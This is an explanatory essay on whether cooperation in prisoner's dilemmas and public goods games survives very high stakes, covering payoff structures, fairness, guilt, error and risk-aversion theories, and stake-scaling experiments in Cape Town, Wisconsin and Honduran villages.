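# Whether cooperation in social dilemmas holds up at very high stakes

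## Social dilemmas and the different meanings of high stakes

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting (acting for itself alone) whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Paying taxes, conserving a shared fishery and limiting climate change all have roughly this structure. Psychologists and economists have studied social dilemmas experimentally since the 1950s, usually by having people play a simple game and paying them according to their choices. *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 2,636 such studies from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies.

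In a game that strangers play once and anonymously, a player who cared only about money would always defect, but many players cooperate. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence of such cooperation as extensive. But the sums in these experiments tend to be small, and even the better-paid experiments do not go beyond a few hundred dollars, as *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) points out.

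The question is whether cooperation holds up when the stakes become very high, and which sense of "high" matters for how people behave. It is an urgent question for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each may gain by pressing ahead while its rivals hold back, even if all would prefer that everyone held back, and that gain could be worth billions of dollars.

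### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-person social dilemma. Each person chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and the two choices determine what each receives. The numbers below come from an open textbook, Runestone Academy's *What Makes a Prisoner’s Dilemma?*, and can be read as dollars. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

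| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The temptation payoff, T, is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator (here 5). The reward, R, is what each player gets when both cooperate (3), and the punishment, P, is what each gets when both defect (1). The sucker's payoff, S, is what a player gets for cooperating with a defector (0).

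If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who wants money doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

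Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this result. Gächter and colleagues also require that 2R be greater than T + S, so that mutual cooperation yields the largest combined earnings. The example meets this condition because two cooperators together earn 6, while a defector and a cooperator together earn 5.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), the game goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing against the other. In 1950 Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues sometimes cooperated. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game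 played only once. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction between one-shot and repeated games. In a one-shot game, a player meets a given partner once, so cooperation has to come from something other than the hope of future favours. In a repeated game, the same two people meet many times, so even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate for a while.

Television game shows use a slightly different version. In the British show *Golden Balls*, two finalists each choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they get half each; if only one steals, that finalist takes everything; and if both steal, neither gets anything. For a jackpot of $10,000, T is 10,000, R is 5,000, and P and S are both zero. Because P equals S, this is a weak prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting never pays less than cooperating and sometimes pays more. A finalist who feels sure that the other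 will steal loses nothing by splitting, and van den Assem and colleagues note that such a finalist might split just to look nice on television. In the running example, cooperating with someone who defects would cost a dollar. The game show also differs in that one finalist who steals and one who splits take home $10,000 between them, as much as two who split, so cooperation adds to the total only if it prevents both from stealing.

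### The public goods game

Many dilemmas involve more than two parties and allow for degrees of cooperation. Experimenters represent them with the public goods game, in which each member of a group receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, including those who put in nothing.

Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2006), in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?*, write the payoff of member *i* as

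π_i = E − c_i + γC

where E is the endowment, c_i is what the member contributes, C is the sum of all contributions in the group, and γ is the amount that each contributed unit returns to every member. The game is "linear" because γ stays the same however large the pot becomes. It is a social dilemma when γ < 1 < nγ, with n the number of members. The left-hand part of the condition means that a contributor gets back less than she puts in; the right-hand part means that the group as a whole gets back more.

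Kocher and colleagues used a version with n = 4, E = 20 and γ = 0.5. A member who contributes one unit gets half a unit back, a net loss of half a unit, while the four members together receive two units. The table shows what happens if each member contributes either everything or nothing.

| Members who contribute all 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
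| 0 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | – |

If all four members contribute everything, each member's money doubles from 20 to 40. But whatever the other three do, a member who keeps her 20 units ends up 10 better off than if she had contributed them. If the other three contribute everything, for example, she gets 50 by keeping her endowment and 40 by contributing it. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the gain from defecting is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Members can also contribute part of their endowment, so researchers report cooperation in public goods games as the average percentage contributed rather than the share of people who cooperate.

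### Conditional cooperation

A contribution of 10 units out of 20 is hard to interpret because the contributor may be willing to give 10 regardless of what others do, or may have given 10 because she thought the others would. The second attitude is conditional cooperation, the willingness to cooperate if others do or if one expects them to.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured conditional cooperation directly. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens, with a return of 0.4 per token contributed, a little lower than in the example above. Each student first made an unconditional contribution decision, then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. Economists call this the strategy method, because participants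 commit to a response for every situation that could arise.

Answers to such a table would mean little if they had no consequences, so the experimenters made them affect what the students earned. After everyone had decided, the throw of a four-sided die picked one member of each group, whose contribution was then set by her table. The other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth had written that she would give 5 at that average. The pot then held 23 tokens, and she ended with 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. Had she written 0, she would have ended with 27.2. A student who cared only about money should therefore have written 0 in all 21 places. The students knew they would play only once, so none could hope to gain a reputation by writing anything else.

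Thirteen of the 44 wrote 0 throughout. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Six matched the others fairly closely up to an average of about 10 tokens and then cut their contributions back, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and less than 12 percent of the entries in the group's tables exceeded the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggested that this tendency to give less than others explains why contributions usually decline when a public goods game goes on for several rounds. People who give slightly less than they have seen others give will lower one another's contributions, even if most of them are willing to cooperate.

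Forty-four students are a small sample from which to generalize, but the pattern has held up in replications. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found that conditional cooperation was still the predominant type and that free riding was frequent. *The determinants of trust*, a study with large representative samples in six OECD countries, used a version of the same table and summarized each person's answers with a single number, the slope of their contributions against those of the others.

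The students in Zurich earned about $21 on average, so their behaviour doesn't show how people act when large sums are at stake. It does suggest that higher stakes could affect cooperation in two ways. People might become less willing to match what others give, or they might stay as willing but expect others to give less. Either change would lower contributions. In an ordinary game, where everyone chooses at once and has to guess what others will give, the researcher sees only the final choice and can't tell which change caused it. A contribution table separates the two because it specifies in advance what the others give.

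### Five meanings of high stakes

People who ask whether cooperation survives high stakes may be asking about any of five comparisons, and an experiment can raise the stakes in one sense but not in another.

The simplest meaning of high stakes is a large absolute sum of money. Experimenters can easily raise it because participants normally play for tokens. Paying more for each token increases every payoff while the rules and instructions stay the same.

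A second meaning of high stakes is a sum that is large relative to income, since the same sum can be trivial to one person and important to another. Kocher and colleagues ran their game with school pupils in Cape Town, who earned on average about 65 rand in the low-stakes sessions and 339 rand in the high-stakes ones, or roughly $11 and $56 at the exchange rate of the time. Although $56 is not much by the standards of a wealthy country, casual labour in South Africa then paid 5 to 25 rand an hour, so 339 rand was the pay for about 14 to 68 hours of such work. (The participants were about 16 years old, so these wages show what the money was worth locally, not what the pupils themselves earned.) Researchers who want high stakes on a limited budget go to low-income countries mainly because the same sum is larger relative to income there. Van den Assem and colleagues object that the sums still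 rarely exceed a few months' wages, and that culture affects how people treat one another, so findings from one country may not hold in another. They acknowledge that the objection about culture applies equally to findings from rich countries.

There is some reason to think income is the better yardstick. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a study of language models that play such games, briefly compares them with people in experiments and describes the effects of higher stakes on people as appearing when sums become large relative to income. This is an interpretation of earlier work on several kinds of game, not a direct test of the two yardsticks.

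The third meaning, relative temptation, is how large the gain from defecting on a cooperator is compared with the other payoffs. Gächter and colleagues express it as (T − R)/T, which is 2/5, or 0.4, in the running example. The table shows the effect of multiplying every payoff by 1,000 for a player who normally earns $100 a day. For contrast, the last column shows the effect of multiplying only T, by 10.

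| | Original game | Every payoff × 1,000 | Only T × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | $5, $3, $1, $0 | $5,000, $3,000, $1,000, $0 | $50, $3, $1, $0 |
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator | $2 | $2,000 | $47 |
| The same gain in days' pay | 0.02 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Relative temptation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.94 |

Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 turns a gain of about ten minutes' pay into one of 20 working days' pay. Relative temptation stays the same because the rewards for cooperating and defecting grow by the same factor. Behaviour that does not change under such a multiplication is stake-invariant. Raising only T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, keeps the sums modest but makes defection relatively more tempting. It also means that mutual cooperation no longer yields the largest total, since a defector and a cooperator now earn $50 between them and two cooperators earn only $6.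 "Higher stakes" in a business rivalry may mean either that all payoffs have grown in proportion or that the reward for defecting has grown faster than the others. An experiment that scales all payoffs equally is weak evidence about what happens when defecting becomes relatively more rewarding.

Players may also judge a sum against what else might have been on offer. $5,000 seems large to someone who expected to play for $50, but disappointing to someone who had a chance at $50,000 a few minutes earlier. Van den Assem and colleagues use the term "big peanuts" for amounts that people would ordinarily take seriously but that seem tiny in context. Whether multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 raises the stakes in this fourth sense depends on what the player knew beforehand. If she has seen only the larger game, she may have nothing smaller to compare it with.

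The last comparison is with the value of future dealings. When two people will meet again, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Suppose two players have been cooperating in the running example and one defects. She gains $2 at once. If her partner responds by defecting from then on, both will receive $1 per round instead of $3, and a single later round will wipe out her gain. Now suppose the present round alone is worth 1,000 times as much. Defecting brings her $2,000 today and still costs her only $2 in each later round, so it would take 1,000 later rounds to wipe out her gain, even if she valued distant money as highly as money today. If all the later rounds grow by the same factor, a single round is again enough.

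## What theories of motivation predict when every payoff is multiplied

Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the temptation to defect unchanged relative to the other payoffs, but raises the amount a cooperator gives up. Whether cooperation then falls depends on why people cooperate.

The theories are easy to compare in the weak prisoner's dilemma of the game shows because the prize, x, sets every payoff. T is x, R is x/2, and P and S are zero. Suppose a player believes that the other will split with probability p. On average, splitting earns her px/2 and stealing earns her px, so splitting costs her px/2. If she thinks the other is as likely to split as to steal, that comes to $25 for a prize of $100 and $25,000 for a prize of $100,000. If she understands the game and still splits, some other motive must make up the difference. If that motive grows in proportion to the prize,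 her choice will not change with the stakes. If it grows more slowly, a large enough prize will make her steal.

### Inequality aversion

Some people may cooperate because they dislike unequal outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), turned this idea into a formula. In a two-player game, a person's utility is

U = own payoff − a × (amount by which she is behind) − b × (amount by which she is ahead)

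Here a measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and b measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that a is at least as large as b, since people mind being behind more, and that b lies between 0 and 1. A player with b = 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other player. A player with b = 1 would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on a. A player with a = 4 would pay a dollar to take $1.25 away from someone who is ahead of her.

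In the game show, the formula gives the following utilities.

| | The other splits (probability p) | The other steals (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **She splits** | x/2 | −ax |
| **She steals** | x − bx | 0 |

She therefore splits if

p(x/2) − (1 − p)ax ≥ p(1 − b)x

Every term contains x, so dividing by x and rearranging gives

p(b − 1/2) ≥ (1 − p)a

The prize cancels out, so a player with a = 1 and b = 0.75, for example, splits if she thinks the other is at least 80 percent likely to split, whether the prize is $10 or $100,000. The same happens in any game in which all payoffs grow by the same factor, because the formula multiplies sums of money by fixed numbers.

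The condition is also hard to meet. It requires b to be above one half, and since a can't be smaller than b, even a player whose a and b are both just under 1 will split only if they believe the other player is more than two-thirds likely to split. On *Golden Balls*, 53 percent of contestants split, so a contestant with these preferences who had estimated that rate correctly would have stolen. Inequality aversion in this form can therefore explain the splitting only if many contestants were too optimistic about their opponents.

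The prize cancels only because the formula is linear, so a gap of $1,000 bothers a person exactly ten times as much as a gap of $100. Fehr and Schmidt chose this form for simplicity and conceded that it may not be fully realistic. They pointed to experiments in which one person divides a sum and the other has no say, where some people's dislike of being ahead does not appear to be linear. Suppose the dislike grew only with the square root of the gap. A player certain that the other would split would then do the same as long as b√x ≥ x/2, or up to a prize of 4b². With b = 10 (the scale of b is different here), she would stop splitting above $400. A dislike of inequality can therefore leave cooperation unchanged as stakes rise or reduce it, depending on how fast the dislike grows with the gap.

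Even in the linear version, the condition still depends on p after x cancels out. A player who expects large prizes to make other people greedy will therefore steal when the prize is large, even though her own preferences haven't changed.

### A fixed cost of wrongdoing

Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2004), in *Friend or Foe?*, analysed an American show of that name with the same payoffs as *Golden Balls*. Contestants chose "friend" to share the prize and "foe" to try to take it. In the model, a player who takes everything from a partner who chose friend feels guilt worth G dollars. A player who chooses friend and gets nothing because the other chose foe feels "sucker's dismay" worth S dollars. (This S is separate from the sucker's payoff, which is zero here.)

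Choosing friend is then worth p(x/2) − (1 − p)S on average, and choosing foe is worth p(x − G). Friend is the better choice if

G − S × (1 − p)/p > x/2

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds that the other player defects. At p = 0.5 the odds are 1, and at p = 0.25 they are 3.

A player whose guilt feels as bad as losing $1,000, and who feels no dismay, cooperates as long as half the prize is less than $1,000. She therefore switches to defection at a prize of $2,000. If she also feels dismay as bad as losing $200 and thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she switches at $1,600. With the same dismay, she switches at $800 if she thinks the other player is three times as likely to defect as to cooperate.

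Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues call a player with G above x/2 a conditional cooperator, because she will choose friend if she is confident enough that the other player will too. A player with G below x/2 chooses foe whatever she expects, provided she would feel at least some dismay at being cheated. As the prize grows, more people fall below x/2, and the remaining conditional cooperators have more reason to expect defection.

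For example, if everyone feels dismay worth $500, and half the population has guilt worth $1,000 and the other half $5,000, the people with less guilt defect when the prize exceeds $2,000. The others then have an even chance of meeting a cooperator, so they cooperate only up to a prize of $9,000. If they were sure of meeting a cooperator, they would cooperate up to $10,000.

Inequality aversion is a special case of this model. If guilt is b times the prize and dismay is a times the prize, the condition above becomes Fehr and Schmidt's condition and x cancels again. The two theories therefore differ on whether the discomfort of cheating someone grows in proportion to the sum. It may well do so if the discomfort comes from the harm to the other person, who loses $50,000 rather than $50, but it may be much the same at either sum if it comes from breaking a promise or looking bad on television.

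Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues also used the model to estimate how strong guilt must be. Anyone who chose friend must have had guilt worth more than half the prize, whatever she believed about her partner. The median prize among these players was about $2,700, and the paper concludes that guilt was worth upwards of $1,350 for nearly half of the 630 contestants. This doesn't quite follow. Half of the friend choosers played for less than the median, and someone who chose friend for $500 has shown only that her guilt was worth more than $250. (The draft is also inconsistent about how many players chose friend, giving 55 percent in one place and 45 percent in another.)

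The estimate becomes more plausible if guilt is unrelated to the prize a contestant played for, because the share choosing friend was about the same at high prizes as at low ones. But if each person's guilt stayed the same whatever the prize, that flat share would mean that hardly anyone has a moderate amount of guilt, enough to resist a small prize but too little to resist a large one. Guilt that grows with the prize would explain the pattern more simply.

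*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) uses a theory of reciprocity to predict that cooperation declines as payoffs grow. In Rabin's model, people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. The model scores kindness on a scale from −1 to 1/2 that does not depend on the size of the payoffs.

Rabin's example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 6X, R = 4X, P = X and S = 0. If both players expect cooperation, each gives the other a kindness score of 1/2. Cooperating then brings half a unit more utility from fairness than defecting, but defecting brings 2X more in money, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only when X is below 1/4. In the game show, defecting gains x/2 in money against the same half unit of fairness, so mutual splitting can last only while the prize is below one unit. Rabin does not say how many dollars a unit is worth.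 If it were $2,000, two players who trusted each other would switch at the same prize as the player with $1,000 of guilt. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every prize, because players who expect each other to defect have no financial or emotional reason to cooperate.

Rabin proves a general version of this result. If at least one player could get more money by changing only her own choice, the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, and concern for fairness cannot sustain it once payoffs are large enough. This rules out mutual splitting on the game show when prizes are high.

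Rabin built the model to have this property, so the proof isn't evidence that people behave this way. One of the facts he set out to capture was that people sacrifice less for fairness as the cost rises. He cited one study from 1970, which he said partially confirmed this, and also appealed to intuition. He argued that most people would refuse 10 cents from someone who proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar, even if refusing left both with nothing, but that the vast majority would accept $1 million from someone who proposed to keep $9 million. Rabin also warned that there was little research on large stakes and that, anecdotally, people do give up substantial sums to reward kindness or punish unkindness. His expectation is nonetheless common among economists. Van den Assem and colleagues list Steven Levitt and John List (2007) alongside him as arguing that behaviour will approach self-interest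 as stakes increase.

### Cooperation as error

Some cooperation may have no motive at all. Players may misunderstand the game or choose carelessly, and they have more reason to take care when mistakes are expensive. Economists model this idea with quantal response, in which people choose the better option more often than the worse one but not always. In the most common version, the chance of an error depends on how much money it costs. Since splitting costs px/2 on average, the probability that a player who cares only about money splits is

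1 / (1 + e^(px/2μ))

where μ measures, in dollars, how noisy her choices are. If x is tiny, the expression is close to one half, as if she had tossed a coin. As x grows, it approaches zero.

In a quantal response equilibrium, players also have correct beliefs, so p equals the share of people who actually split. The table shows solutions to the equation for μ = $10, a value chosen only for illustration.

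| Prize | Share who split |
|---|---|
| $20 | 40% |
| $200 | 16% |
| $2,000 | 3% |
| $20,000 | 0.5% |

The decline in splitting is gradual because stealing pays only if the other player splits. As fewer players split, there is less to gain by stealing, so splitting by mistake costs less. But the share of players who split never exceeds one half and falls to almost nothing at high prizes. If the contestants on *Golden Balls* split by mistake, the mistake was expensive. With a jackpot of $20,000 and an opponent who is as likely to split as to steal, it costs $5,000 on average.

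This prediction assumes that people respond to the difference between two payoffs. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, use a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce in which people respond to the ratio instead. In the game show, stealing is worth on average twice as much as splitting at any prize. The rule therefore gives a probability of splitting of 1/(1 + 2^(1/μ)), where μ is now a pure number and x cancels as it did for inequality aversion. With μ = 1, a third of players would split whether the prize was $10 or $100,000. A flat rate of cooperation is thus evidence against errors that become rarer as they become more costly in dollars, but not against all forms of error. To rule out the other forms, a researcher would have to check that cooperators understood the payoffs.

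Errors may not explain much even in simpler settings. Bidders in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than theory predicts, and economists have debated whether this is noise or risk aversion. Holt and Laury report that Vernon Smith and James Walker multiplied the payoffs in such auctions by 5, 10 and 20 in 1993, and that overbidding increased slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. It should have shrunk if it had been due to carelessness. Auction bids are only indirect evidence about cooperation, though, because overbidding doesn't benefit anyone the bidder might care about.

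### Risk aversion that changes with the stakes

Players risk getting nothing whether they split or steal, so their attitudes to risk could affect their choice. Those attitudes could also change as the sums grow.

Holt and Laury tested whether people's choices between lotteries change when every payoff is multiplied. Each participant made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both lotteries and rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. Someone who cared only about average earnings would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch. Choosing the safe lottery more than four times indicates risk aversion. Participants were paid for one of their ten choices, picked at random.

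The participants then faced the same menu with every payoff 20, 50 or 90 times as large. At 90 times, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one paid $346.50 or $9. Many participants made these choices twice, once hypothetically and once for cash. Before the cash version, they had to give up their winnings from the first round so that the money would not affect their choices. The table shows the average number of safe choices.

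| Scale of high payoffs | Original payoffs | High payoffs, hypothetical | High payoffs, real cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Real money made people much more cautious. Of the 150 people who faced real payoffs at 20 times the original scale, 84 became more risk averse and 20 became less so. At 90 times the original scale, six of the 18 people chose the risky lottery only when it was certain to pay $346.50. Only 19 and 18 people took part at the two highest scales because the sessions were so expensive.

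Holt and Laury found that stake size had a large and significant effect on risk attitudes when payoffs were real, but no significant effect when they were hypothetical. They concluded that people who imagine high stakes underestimate how much they will avoid risk, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they would cooperate for a million dollars. Kocher and colleagues, in a footnote to their 2006 working paper, report only that Holt and Laury found no significant effect, which is true only of the hypothetical payoffs.

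The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper, pointed out that participants always made the high-stakes cash choices after the others, so the design mixed the effects of scale and order. In a reply, Holt and Laury accepted the criticism and described Harrison and colleagues as having found that making low-stakes choices first magnifies the effect of scale. This suggests that the original experiment overstated the effect.

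Economists often write the utility of a sum x as x^(1−r), where r measures risk aversion. Multiplying every payoff by k then multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor, k^(1−r), so a person with these preferences would choose the same lotteries at any scale. Holt and Laury's result contradicts this convenient assumption, because their participants' choices changed with the scale of the payoffs.

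Risk aversion alone can't make anyone cooperate in the game show. Cooperating and stealing are equally likely to win money, but stealing wins twice as much, so a player who cares only about her own money will prefer to steal however cautious she is. Risk aversion can change behaviour only when combined with another motive, and that motive determines the direction of the change.

The inequality-averse player with a = 1 and b = 0.75 again plays for a prize of $100. Splitting gives her a utility of 50 if the other player splits and −100 if the other steals. Stealing gives her 25 if the other splits and 0 if the other steals. When she thinks the other player is 80 percent likely to split, both choices have an expected utility of 20, but splitting has the wider spread. If she becomes more averse to such spreads as the prize grows, she will need to be more than 80 percent sure that the other player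 will split, and cooperation will decline.

A player who feels guilt may respond in the opposite way. For risk-averse people, each extra dollar usually adds less utility than the last. If half of a $2 million jackpot would pay for everything a player wants, she gains little by taking the other half. If guilt costs her a fixed amount of utility rather than a fixed number of dollars, her choice depends on how much utility the second half of the prize adds. With logarithmic utility (r = 1), the second half adds the same amount of utility whatever the size of the prize, so her choice would not change with the stakes.

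Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible formula to their data, in which r is 0.269 and a second parameter, 0.029, makes risk aversion rise with the sum. Under it, the utility added by the second half of the prize rises until the prize is a little under $200, then falls, and at $2,000 it is lower than at $2. A player with the right amount of guilt would therefore split for $2, steal for $200 and split again for $2,000. The $2,000 result is not a serious forecast, because that sum is far outside the range of their lotteries. But the example does show that a fixed amount of guilt leads to less cooperation at high stakes only if the value of extra money does not fall too quickly.

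### What would count against each prediction

Several of these theories are consistent with a flat rate of cooperation, and also with a falling rate if players' expectations change with the prize. Contribution tables or a record of what players believed make the theories easier to tell apart.

| Theory | Cooperation as the prize grows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear inequality aversion (Fehr and Schmidt) | No change, if beliefs stay the same | People who know that the other will split do so less often for larger prizes |
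| Fixed guilt or fairness (Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues; Rabin) | Falls as the prize exceeds what more people's scruples are worth | The rate is the same for trivial and very large prizes |
| Error that depends on the dollar cost | Falls from at most one half towards zero | Many people who understand the payoffs still split for large prizes |
| Error that depends on the ratio of payoffs | No change | The rate changes with the prize although beliefs and understanding do not |
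| Risk aversion with no other motive | None at any prize | People who understand the payoffs split |
| Rising risk aversion with inequality aversion | Falls, mainly among people unsure of the other player | People who are most cautious with large lotteries split for large prizes as often as others with the same beliefs |
| Diminishing returns to money with fixed guilt | Falls, stays flat or rises, depending on how quickly extra money loses value | Little, unless researchers also measure how much players value extra money |

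## Contributions to a public good and punishment when payments are multiplied

The most direct way to test these predictions is to run the same public goods game at different rates of pay, but few researchers have done so. When Kocher and colleagues ran their experiment in Cape Town, they knew of only one earlier test, which two sociologists at the University of Wisconsin had published in 1980. Both experiments multiplied every payoff by five.

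### Fivefold payments in Cape Town

The 120 pupils played the four-person game described earlier, in which contributing a unit costs the giver half a unit. Kocher and colleagues randomly assigned them to sessions in which a unit was worth either 1.5 or 7.5 rand, with the same rules and instructions. Contributing all 20 units instead of none cost a pupil 15 rand at the lower rate and 75 rand at the higher one, whatever the others did.

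Each pupil made two contribution decisions, the first in the ordinary game, played once. Before learning the result, the pupils joined new groups for a version with a punishment stage. After seeing what the other members had contributed, each pupil could assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one unit and the target three. The groups stayed anonymous, and the pupils answered quiz questions beforehand to show that they understood the game.

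| Average contribution | 1.5 rand per unit | 7.5 rand per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 34.4% | 32.9% |
| With punishment | 41.2% | 40.9% |

These differences are small, and chance alone would very often produce larger ones (the p-values range from 0.81 to 0.99). The figures come from the 2006 working paper. Kocher and colleagues report the same conclusion in the abstract of their 2008 article in *Economics Letters*.

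Average earnings at the higher rate were worth roughly two to eight days of casual work, but they cover both games and include money that a pupil would have received whatever she did. The 75 rand that a full contributor gave up, or 3 to 15 hours' pay, is a better measure of what cooperation cost.

### What a sample of 120 could miss

A large fall in contributions could have escaped notice in so small a sample. The working paper doesn't give standard deviations, but in the Wisconsin and Honduran experiments described below they were about 30 percent of the endowment. If contributions in Cape Town varied as much, and 60 pupils played at each rate, the standard error of the difference was

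30 × √(2/60) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval around the observed fall of 1.5 points then runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 9. A true fall of 10 points, more than a quarter of what pupils contributed at the lower rate, would have gone undetected more often than not. A fall would have had to be about 15 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Kocher and colleagues concluded that findings at ordinary laboratory stakes can be extrapolated to considerable stakes, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong.

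The data count against the theory that people contribute by mistake and make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. In the quantal response model, the probability of contributing c units is proportional to e^(−kc/μ), where k is the money lost per contributed unit and μ is the noise in people's choices. At the lower rate, k is 0.75 rand, and the average contribution of 34.4 percent implies that μ is about 8.3 rand. At the higher rate, k is 3.75 rand, and with the same μ the model predicts an average contribution of just under 9 percent, but the pupils contributed 33 percent. Such mistakes can't explain most of the contributions, although mistakes that depend on the ratio of payoffs still could.

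It is harder to rule out that some pupils had a fixed aversion to wrongdoing, strong enough to make them contribute at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Given the confidence interval, such pupils could have supplied up to a third of the contributions at the lower rate. Kocher and colleagues also didn't ask pupils what they expected others to give, so the flat average could hide two changes that cancelled out. For example, pupils may have expected others to give less at the higher rate but been more willing to match what they expected.

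### Fivefold payments in Wisconsin

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists free ride, does anyone else?*, reviewed the series of experiments that included the 1980 test. In the basic version, 32 high-school pupils in Madison took part by telephone and post. Each had 225 tokens and believed they were in a group of 80. Pupils earned one cent for each token they kept. Each token they contributed paid the group 2.2 cents on average, of which the contributor received less than 0.03 cents. Contributing a token therefore cost a pupil almost its full value, compared with half in Cape Town. The pupils still contributed 42 percent of their tokens on average.

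The high-stakes version paid five cents for each token kept and raised the group's returns by the same factor. A pupil could earn at most $33.25, by keeping every token while everyone else contributed all of theirs. Average contributions fell to between 28 and 35 percent, depending on the method of analysis.

Marwell and Ames had also brought in new interviewers, which may explain the fall instead of the higher stakes. For the only time in the series, pupils' contributions differed systematically depending on who had telephoned them. Marwell and Ames considered 35 percent more accurate because the more experienced interviewers had obtained it. That is 7 points below the original 42 percent. If the high-stakes version also had 32 participants, the standard error is about 8 points, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Even the larger fall, to 28 percent, would not quite be significant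 at the usual 5 percent level.

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of such experiments, points out that the groups of 80 in both versions were fictitious and that nobody can know whether the pupils believed in them. The group's returns also rose in steps, one for every 2,000 tokens. A pupil who thought the others had stopped just short of a step could make money by contributing the last few tokens, so keeping everything was not always the selfish choice. These features were the same at both rates of pay, so they don't explain the fall, but they make the results harder to compare with those from Cape Town.

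Marwell and Ames doubled the payoffs in two other experiments. Pupils who had played before contributed 47 percent, and first-semester graduate students in economics contributed 20 percent. The doubling can't explain the difference, so who was playing evidently mattered more.

The Cape Town and Wisconsin results are both consistent with a fall in contributions of about 5 percentage points, and with no change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* says that contributions change little when stakes rise. That is a fair description of the averages, but the paper cites only one study for it. It also says that higher incentives more often reduce the variance of behaviour than change its average, but neither fivefold experiment found a clear reduction in variance. In Wisconsin the standard deviation was 67 tokens at the original stakes and 72 at the higher ones.

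Marwell and Ames did not expect cooperation to survive at every level of stakes. They doubted that anyone would give up a certain $100,000 for an unlikely chance of $220,000. They argued, however, that the theory of free riding should apply to any sum people find meaningful. In the high-stakes version, a pupil who contributed 70 tokens gave up $3.50 without knowing whether anyone else would contribute.

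### Several days' income in Honduran villages

Experiments in poor villages involve larger sums relative to income, although most of them don't vary those sums. The largest considered here, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. They played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round they received 12 lempiras, and the experimenters doubled the common pot and shared it equally. Participants took home between 98 and 290 lempiras, or two to six days' income at the typical local cash income of about 50 lempiras a day.

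The villagers contributed 53 percent of their endowments on average. They gave just over 7 lempiras in the first round and about 6 in the last. According to Ledyard, groups in simple public goods experiments generally contribute between 40 and 60 percent, so the Honduran average is typical. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of stakes, because everyone played at the same rate of pay and Honduran villagers differ from American students in much more than income.

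Comparing poorer and richer villagers gives a closer test. Twelve lempiras matter more to someone who is short of food, as 44 percent of participants said they were. If people cooperate less when a sum is larger relative to their income, the poorer villagers should have contributed less. Papamichalis and colleagues found that neither household wealth nor food insecurity reliably predicted contributions once they accounted for social ties. This is only weak evidence against an effect of relative stakes, because poorer and richer villagers may differ in other ways that affect how much they give.

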